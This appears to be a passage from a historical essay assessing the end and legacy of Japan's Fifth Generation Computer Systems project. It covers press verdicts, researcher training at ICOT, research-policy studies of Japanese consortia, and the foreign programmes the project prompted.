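The New York Times reported the project's end on 5 June 1992, two days after the workshop, under a headline calling it Japan's "Lost Generation". The article, as reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. It said the industry had changed direction, so that a path that had seemed wise in 1982 was wrong by 1992, and Japan's talent for sticking to long-term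 plans had become a weakness. This explanation fits the technical evidence better than the popular verdict, repeated in Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025), that the project's "ambitious goals" led to commercial failure. A more modest project on the same special machines would have had the same trouble finding users.

The newspaper was less fair in presenting MITI's willingness to give the software away, "even" to foreigners, as a sharp contrast with the project's beginnings. Okamatsu had promised in 1981 to keep releasing information about the project internationally, and Shapiro had reported soon afterwards that the results would be open to researchers everywhere. Giving the software away does suggest, however, that MITI saw little prospect of selling it.

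Fuchi, who had led the research, told the newspaper that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier. He said it now faced criticism at home and abroad "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". It isn't clear whether he was accepting the charge or only reporting it.

### A verdict from 2026

People still argue about the project in similar terms. InterFM's *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026) summarises a radio broadcast by the computer scientist Hideto Tomabechi, who took part in the project from Carnegie Mellon University and often visited ICOT. He credits it with alarming America and Europe into starting large AI programmes of their own. But he thinks researchers should begin with the mathematics and the algorithms and then design the hardware these need, and that the project did the reverse. He argues that the machine became the goal because in Japan it is easier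 to get money for things people can see.

Several of the 1992 evaluators also thought ICOT had spent too much on hardware, and Chikayama's list of obstacles supports them. Tomabechi explains the spending by describing a project devoted to running Prolog as fast as possible, which fits ICOT's early workstations but not the PIMs. ICOT designed the PIMs for KL1 after its researchers had settled on the kind of language they wanted, which is roughly the order Tomabechi recommends. He would have preferred Lisp, which was used at Carnegie Mellon, because it can express statements about relations themselves as well as about the things they relate. Choosing Lisp would not have solved the commercial problem, since special machines for Lisp also failed.

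Tomabechi's budget figure is also wrong. He put the spending at 10 to 15 billion yen a year, two to three times what MITI spent. Ishikawa's total works out at about 5 billion a year over eleven years, and even in the three most expensive years, 1989 to 1991, the average was only about 7 billion.

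## Training of researchers and the verdict of research-policy studies

Even without a product, the project could have benefited Japan through the people it trained. Companies lent ICOT most of its researchers, young engineers who stayed for about three years. In principle, the companies got back employees with experience of advanced research. The loans also let ICOT recruit staff without asking anyone to resign from a large company, a serious step in a country where such companies usually employed people for life.

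But training was too expensive to justify the project on its own, and it makes more sense as a by-product than as the purpose. If the 100 or so engineers that Ishikawa counted were the staff at any one time, and each was replaced after three years, about 370 people passed through ICOT in eleven years. The 54 billion yen then comes to almost 150 million yen per person. The real cost per person was probably higher, because the leading researchers stayed much longer than three years, so fewer people passed through.

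### Tick's four effects

Tick made the most detailed case for this by-product. He had worked at IBM and the American research institute SRI before spending a year at ICOT, and he thought the three research environments were comparable. He then held a visiting chair at the University of Tokyo. He argued that most foreign observers had looked at the project's vision and hardware and missed its effect on the people who worked on it.

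The first effect he described was better communication. In the early 1980s, corporate researchers in Japan normally had few contacts outside their own company. At ICOT, engineers from several companies worked together, used electronic mail and met university professors in working groups. ICOT also valued publication highly, which brought its researchers into contact with others abroad. Warren, observing from outside, also thought Japanese researchers had become far more "plugged in" to the international community.

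The second was education. ICOT taught its engineers advanced computer science in place of the on-the-job training a company would have given them. They also learned to manage research groups and to deal with MITI.

The third was movement between employers. Several ICOT researchers changed companies or left for universities. Tick thought that larger forces in Japan were weakening lifetime employment, but that the change affected the project strongly and surprised some companies. He regarded the movement as positive, though companies that lent engineers for three years and then lost them to rivals may have disagreed.

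Tick believed that an unusually high percentage of ICOT's researchers earned PhDs from their work there, and that several became professors, including at most of the major Japanese universities. Of the people behind KL1, for example, Ueda went on to Waseda University and Chikayama to the University of Tokyo.

Tick called his opinions on all four effects "unsubstantiated". He gave no counts, and admitted that it was difficult to compare ICOT's share of PhDs with that of similar Japanese organisations. A count wouldn't be enough, because the companies may have sent engineers who were already likely to earn a doctorate. To measure what ICOT added, a study would have to follow similar engineers who stayed at their companies. Email would have reached Japanese laboratories even without a national project.

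He was cautious about the engineering experience too. Building the PIMs taught the manufacturers something about designing processors, but he presumed they could have learned it from a more conventional machine.

Tick expected the new contacts to help companies turn basic research into products faster. However, an evaluation by Feigenbaum and colleagues reports that the lack of useful applications and a language outside the mainstream left the computer makers disenchanted. Their reaction provides little support for Tick's claim, but it doesn't refute it, since a company can dislike a project's technology and still benefit from the people who come back.

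Tick also wondered whether Japan would need a project this large every generation to create such networks. He guessed that they would weaken with age but survive, so a smaller effort could renew them. He proposed a permanent Japanese Institute of Computer Science, which would take company trainees and foreign visitors, hire graduates directly, and face no deadline for producing advanced technology. He thought the institute would benefit the country, but expected few supporters because no university, national laboratory or company would see it as in its own interest.

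Japan was already preparing a new consortium, Real World Computing. The Korean policy researcher 황 (1992) reported in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* that a founding committee had met in May 1992 to discuss ten years of research for it.

### What rotation cost the research

The companies could benefit only if people left ICOT, but each departure took experience away from the research. Warren listed two handicaps. Most of the staff were on three-year assignments, which prevented long-term continuity, and ICOT, as he understood it, could not hand-pick most of them. Neither handicap applied to the institutions he thought most comparable: ECRC, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS) and MCC, an American research consortium. Most of ICOT's research leaders, however, stayed for the whole project, which kept its direction steady.

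Even so, Warren judged ICOT's specific achievements to be on a par with those of the other three. If he was right, rotation didn't prevent ICOT from matching them. But he compared only results, not budgets or staff numbers, so ICOT may have needed more money or people to reach the same level.

Haridi and Sundström of SICS went further than Warren, arguing that with a fixed period and temporary staff, ICOT could not get the most out of the project for both science and industry, because the two required opposite decisions.

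An engineer's assignment to ICOT lasted about four years, by one estimate. Science would gain most if well-trained researchers then stayed, but industry would gain most if they went back and took the technology with them. ICOT compromised by keeping most of its key people and letting others leave.

The fixed deadline created a similar conflict. Haridi and Sundström called it "extremely counter-creative" for science. They would have funded the work in stages, basing the money and goals for each stage on the results of the one before. A project that must deliver a machine on a set date will spend its last years on development. In their view, ICOT advanced the state of the art in its early and middle periods, but spent most of the last four years, more than a third of the project, building prototypes of technology it had already envisioned.

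Openness was another difficulty. Scientists benefit from sharing their work early, while industrial projects normally keep it closed. ICOT was closer to a scientific project, but its software ran on its own machines, which made it hard to share. ICOT placed some of the machines with other research organisations to get round this, but those organisations never used them effectively. Haridi and Sundström thought that ICOT lost early feedback as a result and that MITI should have released the software sooner.

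Their argument explains why the project could disappoint both companies and scientists, but it doesn't establish that the compromise was bad. A country that wanted some basic research and some trained engineers might sensibly accept less than the maximum of each. The deadline is harder to defend, because MITI could have funded the work in stages and still sent engineers back to their companies.

### A consortium for basic research

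In 1997, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya examined the advantages and disadvantages of government-supported research consortia as a way to do basic research. They described the project's organisation, activities and achievements, then asked whether the usual explanations for cooperative research applied to it.

One of those explanations is that companies bring different skills. Optics and electronics firms, for example, can develop fibre-optic communications more easily together than alone. Odagiri and the two analysts found that such differences in skills may have mattered less at ICOT than in earlier Japanese consortia such as the VLSI project, which developed methods for making advanced chips. This is plausible because the core members were computer makers with similar expertise, and few if any had a record in logic programming.

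They found a stronger justification in the labour market. Researchers in Japan rarely changed employers, so a new laboratory would have struggled to recruit experienced people. A temporary institute with borrowed staff was an effective way round this. Their finding only partly fits Tick's account. If ICOT also encouraged researchers to leave their companies for good, as Tick believed, it made them less reluctant to change employers and so weakened the case for repeating the arrangement.

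They considered the most important advantage to be the spillover of knowledge, meaning that people who had not done the research could use its results. Having to share the gains with rivals normally discourages companies from doing basic research, but when the government pays and companies work together, sharing becomes the purpose. The special machines were again the obstacle, because they made ICOT's programs much harder to share than its ideas.

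The three doubted whether the project could be a model for future ones, although Nakamura and Shibuya had concluded a year earlier that it fulfilled its primary objective. The two conclusions are compatible, since a project can meet its own aims under conditions that won't recur. The later conclusion is more useful to a government deciding what to fund next, and it carries extra weight because two of its three authors had already defended the project in print.

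MITI's committee had been more generous, crediting the project with major contributions to computing, including removing bottlenecks in software for parallel machines and achieving intelligent interaction based on large stores of knowledge. Later accounts cite Odagiri's study as warning that the committee was strongly biased towards justifying the project and so overstated its results. The claim about interaction supports this warning, because the same committee acknowledged that ICOT never built the intelligent interface it had planned.

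The project also spent far less on research than the industry did. Even in its most expensive years it spent about 7 billion yen a year, while Japan's electronics and communications equipment makers spent about 2,150 billion yen on research in 1990, roughly 300 times as much. ICOT could hardly have changed the industry's direction through spending, so any large effect would have had to come through people and ideas, which are harder to measure.

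### What other Japanese consortia can tell us

Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, complained that most early evaluations of cooperative research relied on anecdotes or a few famous projects. Economists had begun to use data on many consortia instead.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, counted patents and found that companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research as a result and got more out of it. Part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members.

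In a later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) examined which Japanese consortia worked best. They had usable data on about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. They counted each company's patents in the technologies its consortium worked on, before, during and after the project. Where possible, they compared the change with that at similar companies that had not joined. They also allowed for research spending and each company's existing strength in the field, because capable companies are more likely to join and would have patented more anyway. If patents rose by more than these factors could explain, the consortium had probably made research more productive.

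Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another, and somewhat worse when the members competed in the same markets, although the evidence on competition was weaker. They seemed to be most effective when they concentrated on basic research.

The last finding seems to support ICOT, but the others make the prediction less favourable. ICOT's members were direct competitors with similar skills. Sakakibara, using data on 267 companies over 13 years, found that firms raised their research spending when a consortium brought together diverse technologies and were more likely to cut it when the members resembled one another. ICOT had one of the features associated with success and lacked at least one other, and the studies don't show how to weigh these against each other in a single case.

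Even a clear prediction would not settle whether the project failed, because the average effect can be positive even when some consortia fail. If nine consortia each raised their members' patenting by 10 per cent and one lowered it by 10 per cent, the average effect would still be a gain of 8 per cent. ICOT was also far from typical, since the average consortium in Branstetter and Sakakibara's data had a budget of about 9.6 billion yen at 1990 prices, less than a fifth of what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation. The finding on basic research rests on ratings that were available for only 53 consortia.

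Patents are a poor measure of this project because ICOT's main products were papers and software that it gave away. Before 1990, the government also had consortia, rather than their member companies, own many, if not most, of the patents that came directly from consortium research. Branstetter and Sakakibara could count these patents when they studied a consortium as a whole, but not when they studied its members individually.

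### Programmes abroad

Treleaven thought the project's main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. According to Treleaven, European companies and universities had little contact before the 1981 conference, even within one country, and almost none across borders. Government delegations came home from Tokyo convinced that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products. The European Commission responded with the ESPRIT programme and Britain with Alvey, and collaboration between companies and universities became the standard for government-funded research. Treleaven's university, University College London, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

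The basic connection is well supported. Warren and 황 both traced Alvey and MCC to the Fifth Generation project, and Alvey and ESPRIT were under way within about three years of the conference. But the project wasn't the only Japanese example. Sakakibara attributed foreign enthusiasm for consortia to the perceived success of projects like VLSI, after which Japanese chip makers took the lead in world markets, and listed ESPRIT and Alvey among the results. Ray (1993), writing from Japan's science-policy institute, noted a broader belief among Western observers that MITI's collaborative schemes had helped Japan's computer and chip industries grow so quickly. VLSI probably made the method look effective, and the Fifth Generation then added urgency to copying it. Treleaven's claim is too strong if it gives the Fifth Generation all the credit.

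It's less clear that prompting foreign programmes counts as a success. They started years before ICOT had finished its parallel machines, so they were a response to the announcement and would have started even if the research had produced nothing. They also didn't always work well. Werner (1993), in *Towards second-generation R&D consortia*, judged that the first American consortia had often been disappointing and were losing support, especially from companies, because their structure kept them distant from their own members.

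The Fifth Generation project prompted Japan's competitors to spend heavily on their own research, which was a poor way to strengthen Japan's computer industry, if that was one of MITI's aims. ESPRIT alone cost about $5.6 billion, more than ten times as much as the Fifth Generation project by any of the usual conversions. This spending did more for MITI's other aim, contributing to research worldwide.

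Nakamura and Shibuya treated international spillovers as one of their tests of success. Alvey and MCC are doubtful examples of spillovers because Warren described them as reactions to a perceived threat, and a government can react to a threat without using the other country's research. SICS and ECRC are better examples because they shared ICOT's scientific vision and worked on very similar problems.

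By 1992, even Britain, which had responded to the project with a national programme, was unlikely to join an extension. MITI wanted official overseas partners, and Warren's group was interested, but the British ministry required industry to pay half the cost of any research it supported. Warren doubted that companies would pay for work that ran only on ICOT's machines. Even with standard machines, he expected the returns to be too distant for most companies.
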